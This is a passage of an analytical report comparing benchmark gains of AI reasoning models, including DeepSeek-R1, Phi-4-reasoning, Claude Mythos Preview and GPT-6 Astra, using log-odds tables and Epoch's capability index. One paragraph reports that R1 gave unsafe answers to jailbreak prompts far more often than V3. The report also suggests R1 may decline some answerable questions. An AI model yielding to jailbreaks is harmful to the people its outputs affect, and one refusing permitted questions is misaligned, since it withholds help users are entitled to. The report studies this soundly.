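Guo and colleagues compare the two models on 20 benchmarks. The table ranks them by log-odds gain.

| Benchmark | V3 | R1 | Gain in points | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 79.8% | 40.6 | 1.81 |
| CNMO 2024, Chinese mathematics olympiad | 43.2% | 78.8% | 35.6 | 1.59 |
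| MATH-500, contest problems | 90.2% | 97.3% | 7.1 | 1.36 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming contests | 36.2% | 65.9% | 29.7 | 1.23 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, open-ended requests | 70.0% | 87.6% | 17.6 | 1.11 |
| ArenaHard, difficult open-ended requests | 85.5% | 92.3% | 6.8 | 0.71 |
| C-Eval, Chinese exam questions | 86.5% | 91.8% | 5.3 | 0.56 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1% | 71.5% | 12.4 | 0.55 |
| FRAMES, questions on long documents | 73.3% | 82.5% | 9.2 | 0.54 |
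| MMLU-Pro, a harder MMLU | 75.9% | 84.0% | 8.1 | 0.51 |
| MMLU-Redux, a corrected MMLU | 89.1% | 92.9% | 3.8 | 0.47 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 42.0% | 49.2% | 7.2 | 0.29 |
| SimpleQA | 24.9% | 30.1% | 5.2 | 0.26 |
| CLUEWSC, Chinese pronoun puzzles | 90.9% | 92.8% | 1.9 | 0.25 |
| MMLU | 88.5% | 90.8% | 2.3 | 0.25 |
| Aider polyglot | 49.6% | 53.3% | 3.7 | 0.15 |
| DROP (F1) | 91.6 | 92.2 | 0.6 | 0.08 |
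| C-SimpleQA, Chinese factual questions | 68.0% | 63.7% | −4.3 | −0.19 |
| IFEval | 86.1% | 83.3% | −2.8 | −0.22 |
| Codeforces percentile | 58.7 | 96.3 | 37.6 | — |

The calculations below leave out Codeforces, as before. A model's AlpacaEval or ArenaHard score is the share of comparisons it wins against a fixed opponent, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

| Set of tests | Gained 0.5 log-odds or more | Median gain in points | Median log-odds gain |
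|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and coding | 4 of 6 | 18.5 | 1.30 |
| Everything else | 6 of 13 | 5.2 | 0.47 |
| All | 10 of 19 | 6.8 | 0.51 |

R1 is not a broad jump over V3 by the working definition, because its gains cleared the threshold on only 53% of all tests and on fewer than half of the tests outside mathematics and coding. It is also not a broad jump over o1, the best earlier model. R1 scored higher on five of the ten benchmarks with scores for both models, each time by less than 0.5 log-odds.

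Mathematics and coding account for six of the 19 tests but 57% of the total log-odds gain, or 65% of the gain in points. These shares depend on which tests DeepSeek chose to include. Three of the six are mathematics contests that test much the same skill, and averaging them into one result would lower the log-odds share to 40%.

The coding gains were uneven. R1 improved enormously at programming contests, but SWE-bench Verified and Aider, which are closer to a software engineer's work, together accounted for only 4% of the total gain. Guo and colleagues explain that they did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because testing a change to real software takes a long time, which slows the training. o1 had shown a similar gap between coding exercises and real software.

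The mathematics gain also appears on AIME 2025, which came out after R1's training, so leaked questions don't explain it. V3 averaged 3.3 right answers out of 15 on that exam and R1 averaged 11.3, a gain of 2.38 log-odds, which is larger than the gain on the 2024 exam.

### How R1's training shaped its scores

DeepSeek built R1 in stages and published the scores after each one, which helps separate the effect of reasoning training from that of general training.

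1. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with automatic marking of the answers. The result was R1-Zero, which reasoned well but sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same answer.
2. It then fine-tuned the base model on thousands of worked answers in a more readable style (Dev1).
3. More reinforcement learning on reasoning problems followed, with an added reward for keeping to one language (Dev2).
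4. As *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes, DeepSeek then started again from the base model. It fine-tuned it on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, including writing, factual questions and translation (Dev3).
5. The last stage was another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. For the final 400, DeepSeek added general requests and used two further models to score the answers, one for helpfulness and one for safety. This produced R1.

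| Benchmark | V3 | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1% | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| FRAMES | 73.3% | 82.3% | 78.5% | 81.8% | 81.9% | 82.5% |
| Aider polyglot | 49.6% | 12.2% | 6.7% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 53.3% |
| IFEval | 86.1% | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 70.0% | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |
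| ArenaHard | 85.5% | 53.6% | 77.0% | 73.2% | 75.6% | 92.3% |

R1's large gains on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, which test open-ended requests, came entirely from the last stage of training. Dev3, which had already been through most of the reasoning training, scored below V3 on both. The helpfulness model used in the last stage was trained on V3's judgments of pairs of answers, which DeepSeek requested in ArenaHard's format. R1 was therefore trained on something very close to ArenaHard's scoring rule.

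Real users seem to have liked R1's answers too. A week after its release, R1 tied with o1 for first place in the style-adjusted ranking on ChatbotArena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models. So the improvement was probably real, but it is weak evidence that reasoning practice makes a model better at ordinary requests. Excluding AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, only four of the 11 tests outside mathematics and coding cleared the threshold.

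R1-Zero scored higher than the finished R1 on GPQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice science questions, so this gain did come from reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. But DeepSeek's data for that training included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, more than three quarters of them in chemistry or biology. The gain may have come more from direct practice than from skills carried over from mathematics.

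FRAMES, which asks questions about long documents, is better evidence that reasoning training helps on tasks unlike the training data. Nearly all of the gain was present in R1-Zero, before any general training, and none of the reasoning data that DeepSeek describes looks much like these questions. R1 also improved on MMLU's humanities and social science questions, which surprised Guo and colleagues. They suggest that a long chain of thought helps the model understand the question. The largest gains were still in science and mathematics.

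The C-Eval result is less convincing. The base model scored 90.1% and V3's ordinary training lowered that to 86.5%, so most of R1's gain over V3 only made up for the loss. The score also varied between 86% and 93% from stage to stage.

### What got worse

On IFEval, a test of instruction following, the base model scored 58.6% and R1-Zero 46.6%, so reasoning training alone appears to have made the model worse at following instructions. Later training reversed almost all of the loss, but R1 still scored slightly below V3.

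R1's score on Chinese factual questions also fell, from 66.9% to 63.7%, in the last stage of training. That stage included safety training, so R1 may have started declining some questions it could have answered. Its score rose on SimpleQA, the English equivalent. These results don't support a general rule that reasoning training reduces factual knowledge.

The table probably understates the losses, because DeepSeek reports other weaknesses that none of the 20 benchmarks directly measures. R1 was worse than V3 at calling external software functions, holding long conversations, playing complex roles and producing output in JSON, a standard data format. Developers building products on the model often need these abilities.

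Results on safety tests mostly got worse as well. These tests don't belong in the count because they measure what a model is willing to do rather than what it can do, but some of the changes were as large as the gains in mathematics. Without DeepSeek's external filter, R1 scored 35% on HarmBench, a test of refusing harmful requests, compared with 67% for V3. DeepSeek attributes R1's poor result mainly to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics. In DeepSeek's own test of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, V3 gave unsafe answers 36% of the time and R1 did so 86% of the time.

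### Phi-4-reasoning

Microsoft's Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters, about a fiftieth as many as R1. In *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) describe two reasoning models made from Phi-4. They fine-tuned it on 1.4 million problems with worked answers by OpenAI's o3-mini to make Phi-4-reasoning, then added a short stage of reinforcement learning on about 6,000 mathematics problems to make Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

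This is a better comparison than R1 and V3 in one respect. The team started from the finished Phi-4 rather than its base model, so all the new training came on top of Phi-4's ordinary training. The added data covered only science, mathematics, coding and safety. But o3-mini was a much stronger model than Phi-4, and training on its answers may have added knowledge as well as a way of working through problems.

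Both models made large gains on reasoning tests, beating Phi-4 by over 50 points on AIME 2025 and on Omni-Math, a set of olympiad problems, and by over 25 points on LiveCodeBench. A 50-point rise is a log-odds gain of at least 2.2, the figure for a move from 25% to 75%, and a 25-point rise is a gain of at least 1.0. Abdin and colleagues found that even averages of five AIME runs could differ by 5 to 10 points, but that is far too little to explain a gain of 50.

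The models also gained 30 to 60 points on tasks the team had not targeted, such as planning a route through several cities or finding a meeting time that suits everyone. This is real transfer, though to tasks where working through the options step by step obviously helps.

The same report includes 12 scores on what it calls general-purpose tests. Log-odds gains over Phi-4 are in brackets.

| Test | Phi-4 | Phi-4-reasoning | Phi-4-reasoning-plus |
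|---|---|---|---|
| FlenQA, inferences from long texts | 82.0% | 97.7% (+2.23) | 97.9% (+2.33) |
| IFEval | 62.3% | 83.4% (+1.11) | 84.9% (+1.22) |
| HumanEvalPlus, short programs | 83.5% | 92.9% (+0.95) | 92.3% (+0.86) |
| PhiBench, Microsoft's internal test | 58.2% | 70.6% (+0.55) | 74.2% (+0.73) |
| ArenaHard | 68.1% | 73.3% (+0.25) | 79.0% (+0.57) |
| MMLU-Pro | 71.5% | 74.3% (+0.14) | 76.0% (+0.23) |
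| Toxigen, spotting toxic statements | 72.6% | 86.7% (+0.90) | 77.3% (+0.25) |
| Toxigen, recognising neutral ones | 90.0% | 84.7% (−0.49) | 90.5% (+0.06) |
| Kitab with documents, precision | 88.5% | 93.8% (+0.68) | 93.6% (+0.64) |
| Kitab with documents, recall | 68.1% | 74.8% (+0.33) | 75.4% (+0.36) |
| Kitab from memory, precision | 19.3% | 23.2% (+0.23) | 27.6% (+0.47) |
| Kitab from memory, recall | 8.2% | 4.9% (−0.55) | 6.3% (−0.28) |

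Each Kitab question requires a list as its answer, such as the books an author published in a certain decade. Precision is the share of the listed books that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct books that the model lists.

Ten of the 12 scores rose for Phi-4-reasoning and 11 rose for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Excluding the coding test HumanEvalPlus, five of the remaining 11 scores cleared the threshold for each model, with median gains of 0.33 and 0.47. R1's results outside mathematics and coding were similar, with six of 13 tests clearing the threshold and a median gain of 0.47. Two companies using different methods on models of very different sizes therefore found much the same pattern of very large gains in mathematics and moderate, uneven gains elsewhere.

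Both Phi models scored lower on recall from memory but higher on recall when they had documents to work from. The lower scores from memory fit with o1's small gains on tests of what a model remembers.

Phi-4-reasoning scored 21 points higher on IFEval than Phi-4, while R1 scored three points lower than V3. Both reasoning models scored 83%. The changes differed because Phi-4 was poor at following precise instructions and V3 was already good at it. The apparent breadth of the gains therefore depends partly on what the ordinary model had already learned to do.

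The extra training stage used for the plus version had a narrower effect. It raised the AIME 2025 score from 63% to 78%, but the LiveCodeBench score fell from 53.8% to 53.1%. The training problems included no coding exercises.

### Differences on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index gives overall scores for more pairs. The table shows its September 2026 data, with 90% intervals in brackets and differences calculated before rounding.

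| Pair | Without reasoning training | With reasoning training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 133.1 (128.6–135.6) | 139.7 (137.3–140.8) | 6.6 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, July 2025: Instruct and Thinking | 139.0 (135.4–141.0) | 144.8 (142.7–147.6) | 5.7 |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) and Flash Thinking | 135.2 (124.3–136.9) | 136.2 (131.1–139.1) | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025) and Flash Thinking | 135.8 (132.7–137.6) | 136.2 (131.1–139.1) | 0.4 |

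The column headings are a simplification, because the "without" models may have learned from reasoning models' outputs, as V3 did. Three other pairs also probably share a base model. Magistral Small scores 6.5 points higher than Mistral Small 3.1, Kimi K2 Thinking scores 5.5 higher than Kimi K2, and the May 2025 version of R1 scores 4.9 higher than the March 2025 version of V3.

Except in Gemini's case, reasoning training seems to have added about five to seven points, or roughly a year of progress at the pace of the older non-reasoning models. That is similar to the 4.6-point jump between Epoch's two trend lines, but only about half of the 13.6-point gap between GPT-4o and o1. The rest of o1's lead may come from heavier reinforcement learning or other improvements to the model.

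Noise could explain much of the small Gemini difference. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the true gap between Flash Thinking and the February version of Flash could be anywhere from about −4 to +5 points. The comparison with the December version is even less certain.

If the gap really was small, the ordinary Flash model may already have learned some of the same skills. This can happen quickly, as it did with V3. Its March 2025 update, still the ordinary model of the pair, scored 137.1 and closed 60% of the gap to the original R1 within two months of R1's release. Google may also have given Flash Thinking, an early reasoning model, relatively little reinforcement learning. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

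Reasoning training was therefore only partly a common shock. A single method raised scores in mathematics, science and long-document reading at the same time, and it worked for several companies, but the size of the gain varied with the starting model and the training tasks. R1's AIME score doubled while its scores on IFEval and Chinese factual questions fell. A rise in general capability can't explain this pattern, because in the formula behind the index, higher capability raises the predicted score on every benchmark.

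The method also spread gradually, from o1-preview in September 2024 to Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. Counting each release as a separate jump would count the same cause several times.

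## GPT-5, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra (2025–2026)

By mid-2025 most leading developers were training reasoning models, so every new flagship had strong recent rivals. This section examines whether a single model could still raise scores on nearly every benchmark, based on OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (September 2026).

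### GPT-5: 24 points above GPT-4, 2.5 above o3-pro

On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), GPT-4 scores 126.2 and GPT-5 scores 150. By the index's formula, this 23.8-point rise adds 1.9 log-odds on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope of 0.08, and more than the threshold of 0.5 log-odds on any benchmark with a slope above 0.021. If the index is roughly right, the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 easily counts as broad.

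GPT-5 scores only 2.5 points above the best model of two months earlier, OpenAI's o3-pro, which was released in June 2025 and scores 147.5. With a gap that small, a benchmark needs a slope of at least 0.20 to gain 0.5 log-odds. ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, would just reach that gain, while WeirdML would gain 0.2. Even the 2.5 points are uncertain. Epoch fixes GPT-5 at 150 by convention, so o3-pro's 90% interval of 146.0 to 151.3 puts the gap roughly between −1.3 and 4.0 points, a range that includes zero.

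Many people had not been using o3-pro, though. For someone who switched directly from the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored 129.4, to GPT-5, the gain would have been more than 20 points.

GPT-5's score was also close to the trend. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models is at 150.1 on GPT-5's release date, but the comparison is slightly circular because Epoch used GPT-5 to fit the line. A line fitted only to the five reasoning models that had set records before GPT-5 gives 150.5 for that date, half a point above GPT-5's actual score.

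### GPT-3 to GPT-4, and GPT-4 to GPT-5

Epoch AI compared the gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with those from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and found dramatic improvements in both cases. It could not use the same benchmarks for both, because models had saturated most of the ones on which GPT-3 had a meaningful score. By the time GPT-5 came out, o3 had scored 93% on MMLU and o4-mini had scored 99% on HumanEval.

Epoch therefore chose benchmarks that were widely cited in each period, especially those on which the older model had struggled. This probably captures what people noticed at the time, but it makes large gains almost certain. A benchmark on which GPT-4 already scored 90% was unlikely to be included. Epoch also measured gains in percentage points, which favors hard benchmarks over those near their ceiling. The comparison shows that GPT-5 could do many things GPT-4 couldn't, but not what share of all benchmarks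 rose.

However, Epoch had no scores for the original GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, the hardest MATH problems or its mock AIME contest. It used scores from later and probably better versions of the model instead, which makes GPT-5's gain look smaller.

METR's time horizon offers a single measure for all three models. It rose 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Those figures look quite different, but the intervals between releases differed too:

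| Step | Increase | Doublings | Months between releases | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 36-fold | 5.2 | 34 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 25-fold | 4.6 | 29 | 6.2 |

On this measure, progress was about equally fast in both periods. The pace may have changed within the later period, because o1-preview arrived 18 months into it, but an average would not show this. METR's tasks are also mostly technical, so they provide little evidence about breadth.

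GPT-5 probably seemed a smaller step than GPT-4 because OpenAI had released o1 and o3 in between, and users had already received most of the improvement through those models.

### Claude Mythos Preview compared with Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and gave access only to selected partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) compares Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 and two rivals, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last two columns of the table below use the best score among those three earlier models, for benchmarks where at least one rival has a score.

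| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Log-odds gain | Best earlier score | Log-odds gain over it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.8% | 93.9% | 1.30 | 80.8% | 1.30 |
| SWE-bench Pro, harder software tasks | 53.4% | 77.8% | 1.12 | 57.7% | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, nine programming languages | 77.8% | 87.3% | 0.67 | — | — |
| SWE-bench Multimodal, bugs shown in images | 27.1% | 59% | 1.35 | — | — |
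| Terminal-Bench 2.0, command-line work | 65.4% | 82% | 0.88 | 75.1% | 0.41 |
| USAMO 2026, olympiad proofs | 42.3% | 97.6% | 4.02 | 95.2% | 0.72 |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.3% | 94.5% | 0.49 | 94.3% | 0.04 |
| MMMLU, MMLU in other languages | 91.1% | 92.7% | 0.22 | 92.6–93.6% | −0.14 to 0.01 |
| GraphWalks, tracing links in very long texts | 38.7% | 80.0% | 1.85 | 38.7% | 1.85 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 40.0% | 56.8% | 0.68 | 44.4% | 0.50 |
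| CharXiv, charts from scientific papers | 61.5% | 86.1% | 1.36 | — | — |
| OSWorld, operating a computer | 72.7% | 79.6% | 0.38 | 75.0% | 0.26 |

For Humanity's Last Exam and CharXiv, the table gives the scores without tools. With tools, the gains over Opus 4.6 are 0.48 and 1.30.

| Set of tests | Gained 0.5 log-odds or more over Opus 4.6 | Median gain in points | Median log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|
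| Mathematics and coding | 6 of 6 | 20.5 | 1.21 |
| Everything else | 3 of 6 | about 12 | 0.59 |
| All | 9 of 12 | 16.7 | 1.00 |

Mythos Preview is a borderline case. Three quarters of the tests cleared the threshold, which is enough overall. But the working definition also requires most of the tests outside mathematics and coding to clear it, and exactly half did. GPQA Diamond missed the threshold by less than 0.01. Anthropic elsewhere gives the Mythos score as 94.55%, which is higher by a tenth of one question in a set of 198. With that figure, the gain is just over 0.50 and Mythos Preview counts as a broad jump.

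Still, the gains were large for a two-month interval. The median was 1.00, compared with 0.73 for o1 over GPT-4o, and there were gains in reading charts and following links through long texts, which are neither mathematics nor coding. Gains within the "everything else" group were uneven, however, as scores on its older knowledge tests barely changed because they had little room left to improve.

Mythos Preview's gains are much less impressive when measured against the best earlier model. It cleared the threshold on four of the nine tests that have a rival's score, and only one of those four was outside mathematics and coding. It missed the threshold on Humanity's Last Exam by 0.001. Anthropic was pulling ahead in software but catching up in proofs. The olympiad shows the difference between the two comparisons most clearly. Mythos Preview solved nearly everything, while Opus 4.6 had earned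 less than half the marks, but GPT-5.4 had already scored 95.2%.

The Terminal-Bench comparison is inexact, because OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 with a specialized scaffold.

### Anthropic's own index

Anthropic also uses its own index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), which adds internal benchmarks to Epoch's method. The fit draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic warns against comparing AECI values directly with Epoch's because few tests and models link the internal scores to the public ones.

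To look for a change of pace, Anthropic takes the best setting of each of its models and keeps only the models that beat all its earlier ones. It then picks a breakpoint and fits one straight line before it and another after it:

slope ratio = points per year after the breakpoint / points per year before it

A ratio of 1 means no change. Anthropic tried three breakpoints, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. The pace rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6.

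A ratio of 4.3 sounds like a revolution, but the range mostly reflects how a slope handles a single jump. Anthropic's later system card for Claude Opus 4.7 gives the size of the jump more directly. A line through the company's eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 rises 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview sits about 5.8 points above it, or roughly five months ahead of schedule. Suppose the earlier model in each case was exactly on the line:

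- In the 61 days after Opus 4.6, the line rises 2.3 points. Adding the jump makes 8.1 points, or 3.6 times the usual pace.
- In the 134 days after Opus 4.5, the line rises 5.0 points. Adding the same jump makes 10.8 points, or 2.2 times the usual pace.

The shorter the period over which the jump is spread, the more dramatic the ratio becomes. The 5.8 points are the more useful number.

Anthropic tested the ratio by removing families of benchmarks and groups of models, and found it fairly stable. It also did a walk-forward analysis: for each past release, it refitted the whole index using only the data available at the time. Anthropic explains that this checks whether the newest model always looks like a break in the trend until later data show otherwise, but it gives no figures from the analysis.

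Anthropic cautiously concludes that Mythos Preview appears to be above the earlier trend, with large error bars. Most of the benchmarks are too easy to measure such a strong model precisely. Anthropic worries most about the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could give more or less weight to the model's strengths.

**Why Anthropic credits people.** Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, so the company had to ask whether its own models had caused the bend. It gives four reasons for thinking they had not:

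- Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they said they had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time.
- The bend reflects work done before Mythos Preview existed. Any AI contribution would have come from earlier, weaker models.
- Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power to test ideas. Anthropic calculates that a fourfold gain speeds up overall progress by less than a factor of two, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain about ten times larger.
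- Early claims that the model had made major discoveries shrank when Anthropic followed them up. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

The interviews are the most direct evidence, but Anthropic says they are also the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the details are sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information. The timing rules out Mythos Preview as the cause of its own jump, but doesn't show what the model contributed to its successors.

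If Anthropic is right, human research within a single company was a common cause that raised scores in coding, proofs, chart reading and long texts at the same time.

### A jump for one company

Anthropic's next public model, Opus 4.7, did not show a similar jump. It came out nine days after Mythos Preview and is about 1.0 point above the company's earlier trend line, within the normal error. This is consistent with a jump confined to Mythos Preview. But it is weak evidence about Anthropic's later pace, because nine days left no time for Mythos Preview to help build a later model.

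It is harder to establish whether the jump advanced the industry's frontier, because Epoch has no general ECI score for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* says a model needs results on at least four of the index's benchmarks to get one.

The closest substitute is Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* describes it as the first publicly available model of the Mythos class. It scores 162.5 on Epoch's index, 7.5 points above Opus 4.6 and 4.8 points above Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released less than two weeks earlier. But that score is only 0.8 points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, and 0.5 points above the trend line.

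The delay may hide part of the effect. If Mythos Preview was already as capable in April as Fable 5 was in June, it was nearly four points above the best public model of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro, and about three above the trend. That would still have been inside Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval of about 157 to 164. GPT-5.5 Pro closed most of the gap within 16 days.

The jump seems to have been large for Anthropic but modest for the industry. Anthropic had been behind, so comparing the model with its own predecessor made the gain look larger. Limited access also matters, since most users could not use the model for two months.

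### GPT-6 Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September 2026, eight weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives both models' scores on 31 capability tests, excluding combined indices and tests of safe behaviour, and the newer model scored higher on all 31.

| Area | Tests | Gained 0.5 log-odds or more | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
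|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | 3 | 1 | 0.23 | 1.34 |
| Professional work | 6 | 3 | 0.10 | 3.11 |
| Coding | 5 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| Mathematics | 1 | 1 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Science and health | 6 | 1 | 0.02 | 1.84 |
| Cybersecurity | 5 | 4 | 0.44 | no finite value |
| Long documents | 2 | 2 | 2.22 | no finite value |
| Abstract puzzles | 3 | 2 | 0.43 | 9.38 |
| All | 31 | 16 | 0.02 | no finite value |

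The gain has no finite value on tests where Astra scored 100%. Performance on one professional test, which involves reading printed music, is measured by partial accuracy, which is treated in the count as the share of right answers.

Astra's gains over Sol cleared the threshold on 52% of the tests, too few to count as a broad jump by the working definition. The median gain was 8.5 points, or 0.52 log-odds. Mathematics and coding gained about as much as the other subjects. Three of their six tests cleared the threshold, compared with 13 of the other 25, and the median gains were 0.54 and 0.52 log-odds.

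The gains behind those medians varied widely between tests. Scores rose from 22.4% to 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, which involves research work at a command line, but only from 59.9% to 60.3% on LifeSciBench, a biology test. Astra did well in mathematics, scoring 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, up from 83.0%, while the median coding gain was only 0.23. Grouping mathematics with coding, as results from the earlier releases suggested doing, obscures this difference. If cybersecurity also counts as coding, which would be reasonable, seven of the 11 technical tests cleared the threshold, compared with only nine of the other 20.

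OpenAI labels five of the tests as internal or describes them as built in-house. Only two of these cleared the threshold, so OpenAI's selection of its own tests doesn't seem to have inflated the results.

The launch tables also include scores from Anthropic's and Google's models on 24 tests. Astra beat the best earlier score from any company on 20 of them, but by at least 0.5 log-odds on only seven. It tied on one and scored lower on three, including Humanity's Last Exam with tools, where it scored 57.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

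The most striking gain depended on the scaffold. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar environments, and OpenAI reports that the score rose from 7.8% to 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two scaffolds. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard scaffold, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It reached 99.9% with the other, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

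| Thinking setting | Standard scaffold | Scaffold that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The scaffold affected the score more than the amount of thinking did. Even 62.7% is far above Sol's score, so the advance was real, but the gain of 9.38 log-odds reflects how close the score was to perfect more than the size of the improvement.

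### No gain, then six points

Independent testers initially disagreed with OpenAI, though one later published findings that conflicted with its earlier ones. Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. In the version used at launch, Astra scored 61.2, Sol 60.9 and Fable 5.1 65.7. LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that Artificial Analysis and Vals AI had found no major advance, although Astra did well at coding as an agent and made things up less often.

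Six days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra at 53 on a revised index, six points above Sol and level with Fable 5.1. The revision accounts for the difference from the earlier result. The same release can look flat or impressive on an overall index, depending on which tests the index includes and how it weights them.

The individual results are more informative, and they are mixed:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Log-odds gain |
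|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 40% | 59% | 0.77 |
| AutomationBench-AA, business workflows | 60% | 69% | 0.39 |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA, questions about software | 54% | 62% | 0.33 |
| GDP.pdf, professional documents | 27% | 31% | 0.19 |
| DeepSWE, software engineering | 72% | 68% | −0.19 |

Only Terminal-Bench cleared the threshold. DeepSWE fell, whereas OpenAI had reported a small rise from 72.7% to 74.1%.

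Artificial Analysis measures some office work in Elo points, which come from head-to-head comparisons. Astra gained about 90 points on long projects with thousands of files, which implies odds of about 1.7 to 1 that it would beat Sol. It lost about 45 points on GDPval-AA, a set of tasks from 44 occupations. Artificial Analysis noticed that Astra took about half as many steps as Sol on those tasks, so Astra may have been stopping too early.

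The clearest improvement was in the hallucination rate, which fell from 92% to 51% on the company's knowledge test, while accuracy rose by four points. With o3, hallucination and accuracy had both risen.

### What a mathematics score of 170 means

Epoch's results also show that Astra's strengths were uneven. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the model an overall ECI of 166, compared with 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for Sol. Astra scores a record 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167.

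Epoch AI calculates these subject scores by keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimating only the model's capability, using benchmarks from one subject. A mathematics score of 170 therefore means Astra does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with an overall score of 170 would. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.08, the four extra points correspond to 0.32 log-odds.

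Such scores can show that a model is unusually good at a subject for its overall level, that it made a one-off jump, or that a company's models have moved from below average to above average in a subject. They can't show whether mathematics has improved faster than everything else over the years, because Epoch rescales every subject so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Even if GPT-5 had improved on Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times as much in mathematics as in software engineering, both subjects would show a rise of 20 points.

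A subject score can also be based on as few as two benchmarks, so small differences may not be reliable. Astra's three-point deficit in software engineering is more believable because Artificial Analysis also found that it did poorly on DeepSWE.

### Astra and its successors against the trend

Epoch AI's trend line is an unusually fair test of Astra because Epoch fitted it to models released up to June 2026, using data downloaded on 1 September. For 3 September, the line predicts a score of 165.3, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8, which is very close to Astra's 166. Astra's score comes from a later fit of the index that changed Sol's score by about a point, so the 0.7-point difference is too small to be meaningful.

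Anthropic and OpenAI followed in the autumn with two stronger models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Voss (2026) dates the release of Fable 5.2 to 9 November in *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that they are now the top two models on the ECI.

For 12 November, Epoch's trend line predicts a score of 168.0, with an interval from 164.5 to 174.1. A score of 174 would be six points above the line, or about five months ahead of the trend, but still just inside the interval. The interval is wide because Epoch fitted the line to only 13 record-setting reasoning models and projected it five months past the last of them. A single release that day would have to score above 174.1 to count as a break from the trend on this test. Two companies scoring near the top of the interval within weeks of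 each other would be stronger evidence of a break, unless both had benefited from the same change.

GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have the same strengths and weaknesses as its predecessor. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) tested recent models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law and finance. The paper ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but calls it bad at software engineering.

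Hong tested both models and four others on real work tasks from Epoch. Despite the two models' high scores, none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

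## Whether reasoning models improved outside mathematics and coding

Launch tables don't reliably show which kinds of task models improved on, because developers pick the benchmarks and most benchmarks mix several skills. Researchers have tried two better approaches, comparing models on tasks sorted by the kind of thinking required and training models on mathematics alone to see what else changes.

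### Twenty-three kinds of reasoning

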